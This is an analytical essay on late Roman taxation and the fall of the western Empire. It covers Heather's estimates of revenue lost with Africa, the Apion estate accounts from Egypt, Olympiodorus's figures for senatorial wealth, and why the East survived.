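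### What Africa was worth

Nobody knows how much tax Africa paid before 439. The best figures come from the poorer provinces that the Vandals gave back. On 21 June 445 Valentinian set the taxes of Numidia and of Mauretania Sitifensis, the nearer of the two Mauretanian provinces. Heather reports the amounts and says the solidi due were an eighth of the earlier total.

| Province | New land tax (solidi) | Implied former land tax (solidi) | Soldiers' rations still due (units) | Animal fodder still due (units) |
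|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numidia | 4,200 | 33,600 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Mauretania Sitifensis | 5,000 | 40,000 | none listed | 50 |
| Both | 9,200 | 73,600 | 1,200 | 250 |

These provinces therefore did have their tax cut to an eighth, but only the land tax. Taxpayers also owed rations and fodder, which they often paid in gold, and by Heather's account Valentinian lowered the price of these by only a fifth, from 5 solidi a unit to 4. The figures also leave out the other Mauretanian province, Caesariensis, so Heather claims slightly more than they support when he writes that revenue from the rest of North Africa fell by seven-eighths.

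Heather's total of 106,200 solidi a year also needs correcting. The lost land tax comes to 64,400 solidi, and a reduction of one solidus on each of 1,450 units adds 1,450, for a total of 65,850. His figure seems to require that the quantity of rations and fodder also fell to about an eighth of its previous level, which is not how he describes the law.

He then works out how many soldiers the loss would have paid for, using the historian Hugh Elton's calculation that an infantryman cost 6 solidi a year and a cavalryman 10.5.

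| Annual loss (solidi) | Infantry | Cavalry |
|---|---|---|
| 106,200, Heather's total | 17,700 | 10,100 |
| 65,850, lost land tax plus cheaper rations and fodder | 11,000 | 6,300 |

Elton's costs look sound. The law priced a unit of rations, roughly one soldier's food for a year, at 4 or 5 solidi, which is close to his 6 for an infantryman and far below the 25 that Bury assumed for rations. At Bury's price, even Heather's larger total would have fed only about 4,200 men. But the total being converted into soldiers is probably too high. The smaller result is still serious, because 11,000 infantry would have been about an eighth of the western field army, and these were not the rich provinces.

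For North Africa as a whole, Heather estimates a loss equal to the cost of nearly 40,000 infantry or more than 20,000 cavalry. This is much closer to a guess. Subtracting his 18,000 infantry for Numidia and Sitifensis leaves about 22,000, or 132,000 solidi, for Proconsularis and Byzacena. That is only a quarter more than he assigns to the two poorer provinces, although he calls Proconsularis and Byzacena much richer, so his estimate could well be too low. However, much of what Proconsularis owed went to Rome as grain and oil and had never paid for soldiers. After losing these supplies, the government had to find other ways to feed Rome as well as pay the army.

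The tax cuts also lasted. In 451, nine years after the Empire regained part of Numidia, Valentinian excused 13,000 units of land there from tax for five years, hoping that owners would bring them back into cultivation.

### The emergency taxes of the 440s

At first the government tried to collect more from the land it still had. In January 440 Valentinian cancelled special tax exemptions and reductions, and in June he tried to limit the extra percentage that officials from the central treasuries took for themselves when they collected taxes. In March 441 he ended the tax privileges attached to leases of imperial land and taxed church land at the normal rate. The same law ended the highest ranks' immunity from contributing to roads, city walls, weapons and army supplies.

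Late in 444 Valentinian wrote that supplies from his exhausted taxpayers still could not feed and clothe the new recruits, or even the veterans. He conceded that neither landowners nor merchants could bear another direct charge, so he taxed sales instead. The new tax was a twenty-fourth of the price, about 4%, split equally between buyer and seller.

The sales tax could not easily have filled the gap. At that rate, collectors would have had to tax sales worth about 1.6 million solidi a year to replace 65,850 solidi, and more than 2.5 million to replace Heather's 106,200. Nobody knows how much trade the West still had, but Carthage had been one of its greatest ports, and the city's merchants and customers were now under Vandal rule.

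Heather describes the western state as one "run by and for its landowners", and thinks the men at court would have given up their own benefits, as these laws required, only in desperate circumstances. Historians who blame the landowners can cite the same laws as evidence of privilege, but the timing supports Heather's reading, as does Valentinian's admission that such privileges had done less harm in richer days. Nobody knows how much more the landowners paid because of the laws.

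### Why landowners changed sides

A shrinking army had political effects as well as military ones. Heather describes the relationship between the emperor and the landowners as a bargain in which landowners paid taxes and the army and courts protected their property from invaders and enemies at home. The Empire also gave their sons careers. A family might pay for nearly ten years of lessons in classical Latin, because a man needed it for most kinds of advancement and it marked him as civilised.

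When the army failed, landowners had few ways to protect themselves, because they were civilians without troops and could not move their estates. Heather writes in History News Network's *Why Did Rome Fall?* that they had little choice but to reach terms with the immigrants who now dominated their district, because they otherwise risked losing their wealth.

In Africa, Geiseric seized the estates of Roman senators in Proconsularis and drove out many of the landowners who lived there. One of them, Celestiacus, depended on a Syrian bishop who wrote eight letters recommending him to people who might help. Valentinian tried to help the exiles. In 443 he stopped moneylenders from suing them for debts they had run up since their expulsion, unless they had wealth elsewhere. In 451 he gave them first claim on leases of public land in Mauretania and evicted some existing tenants to make room. Exiles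 who obtained these leases had waited twelve years for them, and a landowner in Gaul might reasonably have decided to negotiate with the nearest king before he needed such help.

Gallic landowners made that choice at different times. Some supported the Gothic king Athaulf as early as the 410s. Sidonius Apollinaris, a nobleman whose letters are among the best sources for the period, dealt with Goths and Burgundians in the 450s as self-governing allies within the Empire. Few of these men thought they were abandoning Rome, and Heather believes it took two or three generations for everyone to accept that the kingdoms would be independent. By the late 460s the Gothic king Euric could see that the government in Italy was too weak to stop him. Landowners usually gave up part of their estates in return for peace. The small Burgundian kingdom seems to have taken a larger share than the Gothic one,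 and perhaps lowered taxes to make up for it.

Wickham also thought that owners drifted away from the state as its protection lost value, so he and Heather disagree less about motives than about when this happened and how much it mattered. Heather sees little sign that the government had much trouble with taxpayers before the 440s. He underestimates the trouble, since fourth-century emperors often complained about unfair assessments and arrears. But he has a good case on allegiance, because Roman landowners mostly made agreements with kings district by district, after an army had arrived. If a long-standing wish to escape taxation had been the main cause, some regions should have broken away before any invader reached them, but there is little sign of that outside Britain and north-western Gaul.

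Other historians have questioned whether landowners' wealth was ever independent of the state. In *Agrarian Change in Late Antiquity* (2001), Jairus Banaji argued that Constantine's gold coinage helped create a new governing class, whose members earned gold in imperial service and used it to buy land. Much of his evidence comes from Egyptian papyri, so it fits the East better than the West. Peter Brown argued similarly in *Through the Eye of a Needle* (2012) that the largest western fortunes depended on office and on access to the gold that passed through the tax system, as well as on rent. When that system broke up in the fifth century, aristocrats became poorer and more local in their interests.

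If Banaji and Brown are right, a senator who let the treasury fail was cutting off part of his own income. This makes it less likely that the great families meant to do without the state. They would also have had a further reason to appear at the courts of Gothic and Burgundian kings, since a nobleman who had lost one source of office would look for another. But men who profit from a tax system can still take too much out of it without wanting it to collapse.

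### Soldiers who lived on land or on taxes

How the new kings rewarded their armies determined how much tax they needed. Most historians once assumed that the kings took land from Roman owners and gave it to their followers. In *Barbarians and Romans* (1980), Walter Goffart argued instead that in several kingdoms the government assigned each soldier the tax due from particular properties. Under this arrangement, the Roman owner kept his land and paid the same tax as before, but now to a Goth or a Burgundian. Goffart's theory would explain why so few owners in Gaul and Italy complained of losing everything.

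Suppose a king has 1,000 soldiers who each need 6 solidi a year. If he pays them salaries, his officials must collect 6,000 solidi, keep accounts and send the money to the troops. If he assigns them tax revenue, the landowners who owe those 6,000 solidi pay the soldiers directly. If he gives them estates that yield 6,000 solidi in rent, the former owners bear the loss, and the soldiers will probably expect to hold the land tax-free. With either assigned tax or land, the king has 6,000 solidi less to raise through his treasury and can manage with fewer clerks.

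An emperor who collected tax in Africa could spend it on the Rhine one year and in Italy the next, and he could stop paying a disloyal unit. Soldiers who held their own land or collected their own tax were much harder to move or punish. Settling soldiers this way brought the western government peace without an immediate payment, but the treasury gave up the district's revenue and might never recover it.

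Heather rejects Goffart's theory for the Vandals. He cites the African bishop Victor of Vita, who described how Geiseric's son persecuted Catholics in the "allotments of the Vandals". The phrase suggests a physical place, so Heather concludes that the allotments were land rather than shares of tax revenue. He also doubts that men who had fought their way from central Europe to Carthage would have settled for a claim on taxes. The exiled landowners are stronger evidence, because owners who had kept their estates would not have needed new ones in Mauretania. Geiseric confiscated land only in Proconsularis, where many estates belonged to absent senators, and let owners in Byzacena and Numidia keep theirs. The old tenants probably kept farming and paid their rent to Vandals.

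Heather concedes that Constantius may have assigned the Goths in Aquitaine local taxes and the rents of public land, so the practice probably varied from one settlement to another. Historians still disagree about how violent the whole process was. Goffart called the fall of the western Empire "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand". Heather answers that most of the treaties recognised what an army had already taken.

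Over the next two centuries, military service largely replaced the land tax in the Frankish kingdom, which came to cover most of Gaul. David Bachrach, a historian of medieval warfare, describes the change in a 2026 essay on Medievalists.net that builds on Goffart's later work. The Roman government had given Frankish soldiers land in north-eastern Gaul on which they owed military service but no tax. Other land that Franks bought or cleared was still taxable, and its owners wanted the same exemption for it. In the sixth century an angry crowd killed Parthenius, a royal official who had taxed the Franks. Eventually most landowners owed army service at their own expense. Poor men pooled their resources to send one of their number, and anyone who failed to serve paid a heavy fine.

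Bachrach uses this history to argue that more of Roman government survived than Wickham believed, because Frankish kings still needed records of who owned what. That may be true of administration, but a king whose soldiers fed and equipped themselves had no large fund for rebuilding a salaried army.

### Would a richer state have kept the invaders out?

Someone who blames the landowners could accept nearly all of this and still ask why the West had so few soldiers in 406. Another 20,000 infantry would have cost 120,000 solidi a year at Elton's rate. If the rich had paid more tax, perhaps the government could have stopped the Vandals at the Rhine and would not have lost Africa to them.

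Heather replies that there was not much more to collect. Farms in many provinces were already producing about as much as they could, and fourth-century governments had no quick way to raise output. Emperors had already raised taxes sharply a hundred years earlier to pay for war with Persia. Even in peacetime, the Persian frontier occupied between a fifth and a quarter of all Roman troops, east and west. Heather concludes that the system was not doomed in itself, because the East survived with the same tax system and its own great landowners.

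He also thinks that the invaders were more formidable than they look. He estimates that between 110,000 and 120,000 armed outsiders played some part in bringing down the West, more than the western field army had on paper. This comparison makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is, because it adds together groups that arrived over a hundred years and often fought each other, sometimes on Rome's behalf. He is more convincing when he argues that the Empire could probably have defeated each group separately, but had to deal with the Goths, the Rhine invaders and several rival emperors within a few years.

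Heather also does not believe that the West would have broken up by itself. Its provinces had no armies of their own to use against the emperor. In 368, a general restored order in Britain with only four regiments. The West would have collapsed from within only if Britain, northern Gaul, Spain and Africa had all rebelled at about the same time and taken a large part of the army with them.

These are strong reasons to think that the West would have survived if nobody had invaded, but weaker reasons to think that a better-funded West would still have lost. Heather does not quite make the second claim. He calls the Empire's internal limits necessary but not sufficient for its fall, and he accepts that local elites' reluctance to pay reduced revenue a little. The government had also chosen to forgo revenue through the exemptions that Valentinian cancelled in 440, so it had at least some room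 to raise more. Whether the extra revenue would have paid for 20,000 more infantry or only a few hundred depends on how much tax the rich had been avoiding.

The abandoned expedition of 441 can support either side. The two governments had found the ships and the men, but a Hun attack stopped them, and better tax collection could not have prevented it. But Aetius had needed eastern troops because the West could no longer pay for enough of its own. With a larger western army in Sicily, he might have sailed for Carthage even after the eastern contingent went home.

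## Did the Roman rich pay less tax than others?

Historians cannot compare a western senator's tax bill with his neighbours' bills, because no matching accounts survive. They have to judge how much tax the rich avoided mainly from complaints and laws, which are easy to misread. The evidence is better for sixth-century Egypt, where the tax records of a village and the accounts of a very rich family survive from the same decades.

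### What complaints are worth

Most surviving complaints come from people defending their own position. Lactantius was outraged that the emperor Galerius sent officials to Rome to register its citizens for tax. But Rome had been exempt until then, and a farmer in Gaul who had always paid might have thought the change overdue. Libanius denounced the soldiers who protected villages, but Bransbourg points out in Lizzi Testa that those soldiers were competing with the city elite, to which Libanius belonged.

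Writers also reused each other's themes, and a common one was that Romans lived better under barbarians than under their own tax collectors. The historian Ammianus Marcellinus told of gold miners in the Balkans who joined the Goths in the 370s because they could no longer bear their taxes. Salvian made the same claim about Gaul in the 440s. In 567–568 the villagers of Aphrodito complained in a petition that officials oppressed them more than barbarian rulers would have. A stock complaint can still describe real hardship, and the gold tax on the villagers' arable land had more than tripled in the thirty or so years before they wrote.

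Salvian described Aquitaine and the district to its south as covered with vines, orchards, meadows and running water, so that the owners seemed to hold "not so much a section of ground as a likeness of paradise". He had a reason to exaggerate their comfort, because he was about to accuse them of repaying God with vice. The passage does not refute his complaint about the poor, since good land can support contented landlords and desperate tenants at the same time. But it does make it unlikely that taxes had emptied the best farmland in Gaul.

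Praise of the state's finances is no more reliable as evidence than complaint. Cassiodorus, writing in the king's name, said that in Gothic Italy the treasury had grown without ruining private interests. The churchman Ennodius, in a speech in the king's honour, claimed that public and private wealth had risen together.

Cecconi notes that some complaints were well founded and came from desperate people, while others were ritual. One way to tell them apart is to look for agreement between writers who had different interests. Two such writers criticized Petronius Probus, a Roman senator who governed a large part of the Empire as praetorian prefect. Ammianus, a pagan and former army officer, wrote that Probus squeezed people of every condition to enrich himself. The Christian scholar Jerome wrote that Probus's unjust taxes had ruined his provinces before the barbarians could. This is good evidence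 that a very rich man took too much from other people, but it does not show what he paid on his own estates.

City councillors insisted that their duties were ruining them, and some escaped by becoming bishops, who were exempt. After church councils in 359, the authorities made such men choose between their property and their church office. According to Bransbourg, they kept the property and gave up the exemption, so the duties evidently cost them less than their estates were worth.

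People may also have been angrier about the collectors than about the rates. The French historian Jean-Michel Carrié, whose work Cecconi summarises, doubts that the tax burden rose steadily after the early Empire, and thinks that harassment by collectors did the most social harm. If he is right, even honest complaints may be poor evidence of how much people owed.

### What laws are worth

A law against tax evasion is evidence that ministers believed some people were evading tax. Such laws seldom include figures, so they cannot show what share of great landowners did so. Historians, including Bransbourg, have often taken the repetition of these laws as a sign that they failed, since an emperor would not need to repeat a law that his subjects obeyed.

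Several laws from the reign of Valentinian I and Valens show why counting repeated laws is risky. In April and June 365 the emperors sent the prefect Mamertinus two orders, in nearly the same words, limiting the men who collected clothing for the army in Africa to one year in the job. *The Reform of the Tax Collection System in Late Antiquity* treats the two texts as slightly different versions of a single provision. If so, the June text is not evidence that officials in Africa had ignored the April one.

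The law about Cilicia is a different kind of repetition, because it adapted the emperors' reform of tax collection to a province that lacked the staff for it. The emperors also threatened officials who kept qualified men off the list of tax receivers as a favour, which is evidence of enforcement, though not of success. But sometimes emperors repeated a law because people had defied it. The same emperors told a governor in the western Balkans that the prefect's staff had gone back into the provinces, against orders, to collect taxes for their own profit. The emperors ordered that any offender be made to serve as a tax receiver.

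Arrears are just as ambiguous, because they could come from powerful men who refused to pay or from poor districts that could not. Even a complete list of the remissions in the law codes would therefore not show how much of the forgiven debt the rich had owed.

Emperors did not always know who was keeping the money either. In an edict of 538, Justinian wrote that Egyptian taxpayers all swore they had paid in full, but that local officials, councillors, collectors and his own prefects had arranged matters so that nobody could find out what had happened to the revenue. Although he had far more documents than any modern historian, he could only accuse everyone involved in collecting the tax.

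The best evidence that some rich westerners legally paid less tax than others is an embarrassing admission by Valentinian III, who conceded in a law of 441 that the highest ranks had enjoyed exemptions. He did not say how much revenue the state had lost through them.

The protests of western senators are harder to interpret. Cecconi finds that they did not resent the ordinary land tax when emperors extended it to Italy, although they were among its largest payers. They protested more about the special gold charges on their own order. They may have accepted the land tax as fair, or had ways of keeping it low. Historians have also cited small bronze plates, which travellers fixed to their carriages, as proof that senators passed through customs without paying. Cecconi warns that some have read too much into the plates.

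### A village and a great estate in Egypt

Papyri from Aphrodito, a large village in the Nile valley, include a tax register and the papers of Dioscorus, a local landowner with official duties. *The Aphrodito Cadaster* (2010) describes local officials' land survey, which listed the area of sown land, reed beds, vineyards and gardens. The survey drew on data from at least three earlier officials, which implies a serious effort by the government.

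The Apions, a family of senatorial rank, had estates just over 200 kilometres away, around the city of Oxyrhynchus. Hundreds of their accounts survive, mostly from 525 to 580. In his chapter in Lizzi Testa, Bransbourg tested whether the village's tax rates could explain the payments in the family's accounts.

Landowners in both places paid one tax in gold and another in grain. The grain tax mainly fed Constantinople. According to *Egypt and the Political Economy of Empire*, the government shipped the city more than 240 million kilograms of grain a year in the early sixth century. The grain tax was about 1.5 artabas (an artaba was roughly 39 litres) per aroura of arable land, and a little over half an artaba per aroura of vineyard. The gold tax rate changed several times.

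| Period | Arable land (carats of gold per aroura) | Vineyard (carats of gold per aroura) |
|---|---|---|
| Until 536 | 2 | 20 |
| 537–551 | 3 | 21.5 |
| Late 550s to early 560s | 4 | 23 |
| 565–568 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| 570s to 590s | 3 | 21.5 |
| End of the century | 2 | 20 |

A solidus equalled 24 carats. The rates up to 568 come from Aphrodito, and the later ones come from Oxyrhynchus and an imperial law.

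The Apions' accounts take some work to interpret, because the family also passed on taxes from several villages it did not own. Two papyri list these payments separately.

| Item | 540–542 | 586–587 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold tax on the family's own land (solidi) | 6,918 | 13,542 |
| Gold tax from the villages (solidi) | 5,685 | 5,527 to 6,526 |
| Grain tax from the villages (artabas) | not known | 53,495 |
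| Gold due to the estate (solidi) | 14,325 | 18,520 |

### Working back from tax to land

If the villages around Oxyrhynchus paid the same rates as Aphrodito, we can estimate how much land they had from their tax payments. In 540–542 they paid 5,685 solidi, or about 136,450 carats. Aphrodito's rates at the time were 3 carats per aroura of arable land and 21.5 per aroura of vineyard. If 3.5% of the land was vineyard, the average charge was about 3.65 carats per aroura, so the payment covered about 37,400 arouras.

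The grain tax gives a second estimate, from an account some 45 years later. In 586–587 the villages owed 53,495 artabas. With the same mix of land, the average charge was about 1.47 artabas per aroura, which implies about 36,400 arouras. Using a more elaborate calculation in *Capital in the Sixth Century*, Bransbourg (2016) finds that both taxes imply about 37,500 arouras, or a little over 10,000 hectares.

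The agreement is impressive, since the two papyri deal with different taxes and the rates come largely from another district. The areas would not have matched if either tax had been much heavier around Oxyrhynchus than in Aphrodito. But the match also depends on how much of the land was vineyard. With no vineyards, the gold payment of 540–542 implies 45,500 arouras, and with 5% vineyard it implies 34,800. A vineyard share of 3.5% fits the villages' gold and grain payments in 586–587 if the lower of the two possible gold totals is correct. With the higher total, the areas at the two dates would differ by about 13%.

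Comparing the Apions' taxes with the villages' gives an estimate of the family's own land. In 540–542 the Apions' gold tax was 1.22 times the villages', so at equal rates they had about 45,600 arouras of their own. Another papyrus, from late in the century, records them delivering 140,618 artabas of grain tax in total. Subtracting the villages' 53,495 leaves 87,123, which is 1.63 times the villages' amount and implies about 61,000 arouras. On these figures the estate had grown by about a third, close to the "little over 30%" that Bransbourg calculates. The gold due to the estate rose by 29% over the same period, so this growth looks realistic.

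The family's gold tax rose much faster, by 96%, even though the rate was the same at both dates. A third more land would have brought the bill to about 9,300 solidi, but the Apions paid 13,542. The villages' gold payments hardly changed, so a general tax increase cannot explain the difference. Bransbourg proposes that the Apions had begun to pay part of their grain tax in gold, and finds that a share of one third fits the figures best. The government is known to have sold grain for gold, and a slightly later document converts the whole grain tax of two districts into gold.

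Without that conversion, the Apions would have paid about 5.3 carats per aroura in gold, while the villagers paid between 3.5 and 4.2. The accounts are therefore puzzling because the rich family paid so much, when a tax privilege would have lowered its rate. Bransbourg concludes that the Apions and the small farmers of Aphrodito faced very similar rates.

### What equal rates could hide

His method would not detect a constant discount on both taxes. If the Apions had paid only 80% of the normal rate on both taxes at both dates, their land would appear a fifth smaller than it was each time, but its growth would look the same. The method would detect a discount on only one tax, or one that they obtained between the two dates, because either would have distorted the comparison. A large permanent discount still seems unlikely, because gold tax took 48% of the gold due to the estate in 540–542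 and 73% in 586–587, although those receipts probably included some of the tenants' taxes.

The family could have benefited from how its land was registered. Bransbourg notes that over 95% of the land in the accounts was *taxed* as arable, but some of it may not have been growing grain. An owner who got a vineyard listed as arable in the 540s saved 18.5 carats an aroura, more than three-quarters of a solidus, while still paying the full official rate for arable land.

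The evidence also has a gap in the 560s. Both of the Apion family's accounts come from periods when the rate on arable land was 3 carats, while the villagers of Aphrodito wrote their petition when it was 6.5. If the Apions avoided that increase, these two accounts would not show it.

The family's accounts are in solidi of the Alexandrian standard, which differed from the imperial standard by between under 1% and about 10% in surviving records. Historians disagree about whether the coins were lighter or the difference covered fees, conversion and transport. This makes small tax discounts very hard to detect, and it also suggests how a family that handled other people's taxes could profit from them.

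McConnell, in *Getting Rich in Late Antique Egypt*, argues that the Apions grew rich through the taxes they collected for the state. Other historians had attributed their wealth to surplus from their farms. A family could pay the normal rate on its own fields and still gain far more from the tax system than a villager did.

It is uncertain how far this evidence applies elsewhere. The two districts in which the Apions managed land owed about 350,000 artabas of grain a year, roughly 4% of what Egypt shipped to Constantinople. The accounts date from 64 and 110 years after Romulus Augustulus was deposed, and come from a province under an eastern government that could still enforce its demands. Bransbourg declines to generalise from them. Specialists on Egypt may still revise these findings, since more than a dozen further estate accounts have come to light. Benaissa, in *Reflections on Some New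 Accounts from the Sixth-Century Apion Estate*, calls them the largest batch since 1924 and thinks they justify a fresh look at how the estate worked.

Even so, the Egyptian evidence weakens the common assumption that senatorial rank, great wealth and a role in tax collection automatically gave western senators a low tax rate. The Apions had all three and did not have a low rate. If western senators did pay much less, the obvious candidate for an explanation is a weaker government. That explanation fits the period after 439 better than the period before 406, when western governments were much stronger.

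### The documents missing from the West

A western senator could have paid too little tax because officials charged him less per taxable unit than his neighbours, or because the register left out some of his land. Suppose he owned land worth 100 units, but the register listed only 80, and he paid 1.5 solidi on each while his neighbours paid 2. He would have paid 120 solidi instead of 200. Comparing his tax receipts with his neighbours' would reveal the lower rate, but finding the missing units would require an independent inventory of the estate.

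Roman officials did produce inventories of the right kind. Cecconi quotes the early third-century jurist Ulpian's list of what an owner had to declare. It included the farm's name and location, its two nearest neighbours, the area under the plough, the number of vines and olive trees, and the extent of meadow, pasture and woodland. The owner valued the property himself. In the later Empire, owners generally also swore that they had hidden nothing, but the returns were still their own accounts of what they had.

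A confiscation record would be more trustworthy, because the officials who wrote it were trying to find everything. A law of 369, addressed to Petronius Probus, required the governor's staff to list all the property of a condemned man, from vineyards and woods to buildings and slaves, and to send the emperor a detailed report. If one of those reports turned up for a western senator, along with his entry in the tax register and a few years of receipts from his district, historians could calculate his tax discount. They would need several such cases, from before and after the loss of Carthage, to know whether the great families had been underpaying all along or had stopped paying when the state could no longer protect them.

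## Private fortunes, public revenue and the survival of the East

No western senator's tax bill survives, but the size of the largest fortunes limits how much tax the state could have lost from their owners. Tax avoidance by the richest families could have deprived the emperor of the money for a large part of an army only if their combined income was more than a small fraction of his revenue. If it was nearly as large as his revenue, even a modest tax discount was expensive. One ancient writer gave enormous figures for these families' incomes.

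### Four thousand pounds of gold a year

Olympiodorus, an Egyptian with influence at the court of Constantinople, wrote a Greek history of western events between 407 and 425. The work is lost, but Photius, a ninth-century patriarch, summarized it in detail. *Probus' Praetorian Games* (Cameron 1984) reproduces the passage on Roman wealth. Many households at Rome received 4,000 pounds of gold a year from their properties, along with grain, wine and other produce that would have sold for a third of that amount. Households of the second rank received 1,000 or 1,500 pounds.

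At 72 solidi to the pound, the 4,000 pounds of gold that one of the richest houses received was worth 288,000 solidi. Produce added 96,000, for a total of 384,000. Bransbourg, in Lizzi Testa, compares this with the historian Michael Hendy's estimate of the eastern budget under Justinian, about 4 million solidi. Ten such houses would together have had 3.84 million, almost as much as that budget.

Olympiodorus also recorded what three families spent on the games that a young nobleman gave as praetor. Probus spent 1,200 pounds of gold in the 420s, Symmachus spent 2,000 on his son's games before 410, and Maximus spent 4,000 on his son's. Cameron thinks Olympiodorus chose the three to illustrate different levels of wealth, with Symmachus in the middle. Symmachus's 2,000 pounds came to 144,000 solidi, enough to pay 24,000 infantry for a year at 6 solidi a man. The extravagance is easy to believe,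 because in his letters he kept asking friends for Spanish racehorses, antelopes and crocodiles.

The figure of 4,000 pounds is not very reliable. It comes from one writer, Olympiodorus, through another man's summary. Every amount in the passage is a round number of hundredweights of gold, and the "forty" behind this figure is a single Greek letter, which a copyist could easily have got wrong. The two main manuscripts disagree about the name of Probus's father. Olympiodorus wrote that "many" households had such incomes, which could mean five or fifty, and he did not say whether the incomes were before or after tax. His figures also describe Rome in the early fifth century, while Hendy's describe the eastern half of the Empire a century later.

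Gibbon was also wary of the sums said to have been spent on games. In a footnote now in an online library of Christian texts, CCEL's *Note 027*, he called them a "popular estimation" and struggled to square them with a law that set the senior praetor's expenses at 25,000 folles. A follis could be a purse of 125 silver pieces or a copper coin worth a tiny fraction of one. The law therefore required either more than 3 million silver pieces or fewer than 1,200, a range too wide to be much help in checking the sums.

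The income of Melania, an heiress who gave up her fortune for a religious life, is a better check on Olympiodorus's figures. Jones, in *The Later Roman Empire*, cites a biography by one of her contemporaries that put her income at about 120,000 solidi. That is in the middle of the range for a household of the second rank, which would have had 1,000 to 1,500 pounds of gold and a third more in produce, or 96,000 to 144,000 solidi in total. Her biographer had a motive to exaggerate what she renounced, but the agreement makes Olympiodorus's lower figures fairly credible.

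The top figure is harder to accept. An income of 384,000 solidi would have paid for 64,000 infantry, about 70% of the western field army on paper. Ten such incomes would have paid for 640,000, roughly as many soldiers as the *Notitia Dignitatum* implies for both halves of the Empire. Soldiers' pay and rations were only part of an army's cost, but ten families with that much money are still hard to imagine. Either very few families reached 4,000 pounds or the number is too high.

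### How large was the state's own income?

Estimates of public revenue are no more certain than those of private fortunes. LibreTexts' *East Versus West*, an online textbook chapter, gives yearly revenues of roughly 270,000 pounds of gold for the East and 20,000 for the West. Its eastern figure is nearly five times Hendy's. The table shows how many houses with 384,000 solidi a year would match each estimate.

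| Estimate | Solidi a year | Houses needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Western revenue (LibreTexts) | 1.4 million | 4 |
| Eastern revenue under Justinian (Hendy) | 4 million | 10 |
| Rations for the army of both halves, about 390 (Bury) | 12.5 million | 33 |
| Eastern revenue (LibreTexts) | 19.4 million | 51 |

Bury's total is probably too high. The western figure of 1.4 million may fit the mid-fifth century, when the state had shrunk, better than it fits 395. If so, a handful of families could have rivalled the government only after it had lost much of its territory. In 395 it would probably have taken the whole senatorial aristocracy.

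Private wealth could weaken an emperor even if no family came near his income, because rich men had less need of the salaries he offered. Under Justinian, the praetorian prefect of Africa had a salary of 100 pounds of gold a year. A senator of the second rank at Rome received ten to fifteen times as much from his land. Jones doubts that such salaries attracted men this rich, although an unscrupulous official could make far more from a high office than his salary. Many western nobles served just long enough to gain the rank they thought their families deserved, and Symmachus spent only about three years of his life in office.

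Eastern senators depended more on the emperor than western ones did. The writer John Lydus tells of Paul, a praetorian prefect's son and consul in 498, who had borrowed heavily from a fellow senator, Zenodotus. Paul could not repay the loan, and Zenodotus could not write it off, without being ruined. The emperor Anastasius gave Paul 2,000 pounds of gold, half to clear the debt and half for a fresh start. Jones infers that a leading senator at Constantinople had about as much in total as a middling one at Rome received in a year. One anecdote is weak evidence for this, but spending on games also suggests that eastern senators were poorer. No praetor at Constantinople had to spend more than the equivalent of about 70 pounds of gold. Symmachus spent 2,000 at Rome, though he did so to impress people and not because a law required it.

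### Was land ownership becoming more concentrated?

Large fortunes long predated the crisis. Keith Hopkins traced their growth in a 1980 essay on taxes and trade, reprinted in a collection with an *Afterword* by Jongman (2017). In the early second century senators had to keep a third of their fortunes in Italian land, and an emperor later lowered this to a quarter. The rule implies that senators already owned a great deal outside Italy. Hopkins argued that rents and taxes competed for the same limited surplus, so a state that took less than a tenth of total output left landlords room to take more.

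*A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires*, by Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel, estimates income differences both between and within regions for the Roman Empire of about 165 and Han China of about the year 2. It finds that China was more unequal and its government more extractive. No comparable estimate exists for 395.

Jones thought that western fortunes kept growing mainly through inheritance. When a senatorial family died out, its land usually passed to another senatorial family by marriage, adoption or bequest. New men brought their own money, and after five centuries a few families had collected the estates of many. This process did not depend on tax evasion. It could also reverse, since the children of a large family divided its land. Petronius Probus, perhaps the richest senator of the late fourth century, left four sons and a daughter.

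Near Enna in Sicily, archaeologists uncovered a country house with thirty-odd rooms and a 200-foot corridor paved with a mosaic of hunters loading wild animals onto ships. It may have belonged to the family of Symmachus, who mentions fifteen country villas in his letters. The mosaic shows that the owner was rich, but not how many farms paid for it or whether the family's holdings had grown since his grandfather's time.

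The only firm measurements come from Egypt. Late in the sixth century, the Apions' own land and some small neighbouring plots accounted for about a quarter of the grain tax in the two districts where the family managed land. In the early 540s, when the estate was smaller, the share was probably under a fifth.

One great family was expanding its holdings quickly, but the villages held about as much land in the 580s as in the 540s. Bransbourg, in Lizzi Testa, infers from this that a substantial class of middling farmers survived, and the tax register of another village, Temseu Skordon, supports his view. Ownership in this part of the East became more concentrated while the government was still collecting its taxes in full.

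In the West, the great fortunes shrank when the state did. According to a review in Reviews in History, Wickham's 2005 survey, *Framing the Early Middle Ages*, found that post-Roman aristocrats outside France and Syria were poorer than their predecessors and owned land over a smaller area. Peasants did comparatively well once regular taxation weakened. Western landholding was therefore probably most concentrated around 400. A family like Melania's could hold estates in Italy, Sicily, Africa and Spain only while one government protected them all.

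### Why the East survived

Jones insisted that a problem cannot completely explain the western collapse if the East had the same problem and survived. Corruption, patronage, tax remissions and the tax system itself were common to both halves, so none of them is a complete explanation. Jones adds that the East had more monks and clergy to support, and even stricter rules tying tenants to the land. Concentrated wealth is a better explanation because the two halves differed in how concentrated wealth was.

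Jones thinks that the East had more medium-sized landowners and almost certainly more peasants who owned their farms. These peasants kept more of their harvest because their tax was lower than the rent they would have paid a landlord. He thinks the state also gained because small owners paid the full rate, while great senators could avoid it. Western nobles came to hold most of the top posts and treated their own class gently. Eastern emperors gave more of those posts to men who had risen by ability and needed the emperor's favour. Jones found that tax collectors took fees fifty or sixty times higher in the West than in the East.

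The fees are his best evidence, because they point to a difference in administration without relying on guesses about private wealth. Money that a farmer paid in fees was not available for tax. His claim about evasion is weaker, since the Apions seem to have paid the normal rate. It would be circular to assume that western senators did not, and then use that assumption to explain why the West was poorer.

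Jones also gives the East two advantages unrelated to who owned the land. It was probably richer and more densely settled from the start. He points out that the largest surviving Roman monuments are mostly in the eastern provinces, while Britain, northern Gaul and the Danube lands have very few. When armies gathered around Paris and Châlons in the fourth century, the government had to cart supplies from Aquitaine. He concludes, from what he calls meagre figures, that the African provinces, the richest group in the West, yielded only a third or a quarter as much revenue as Egypt.

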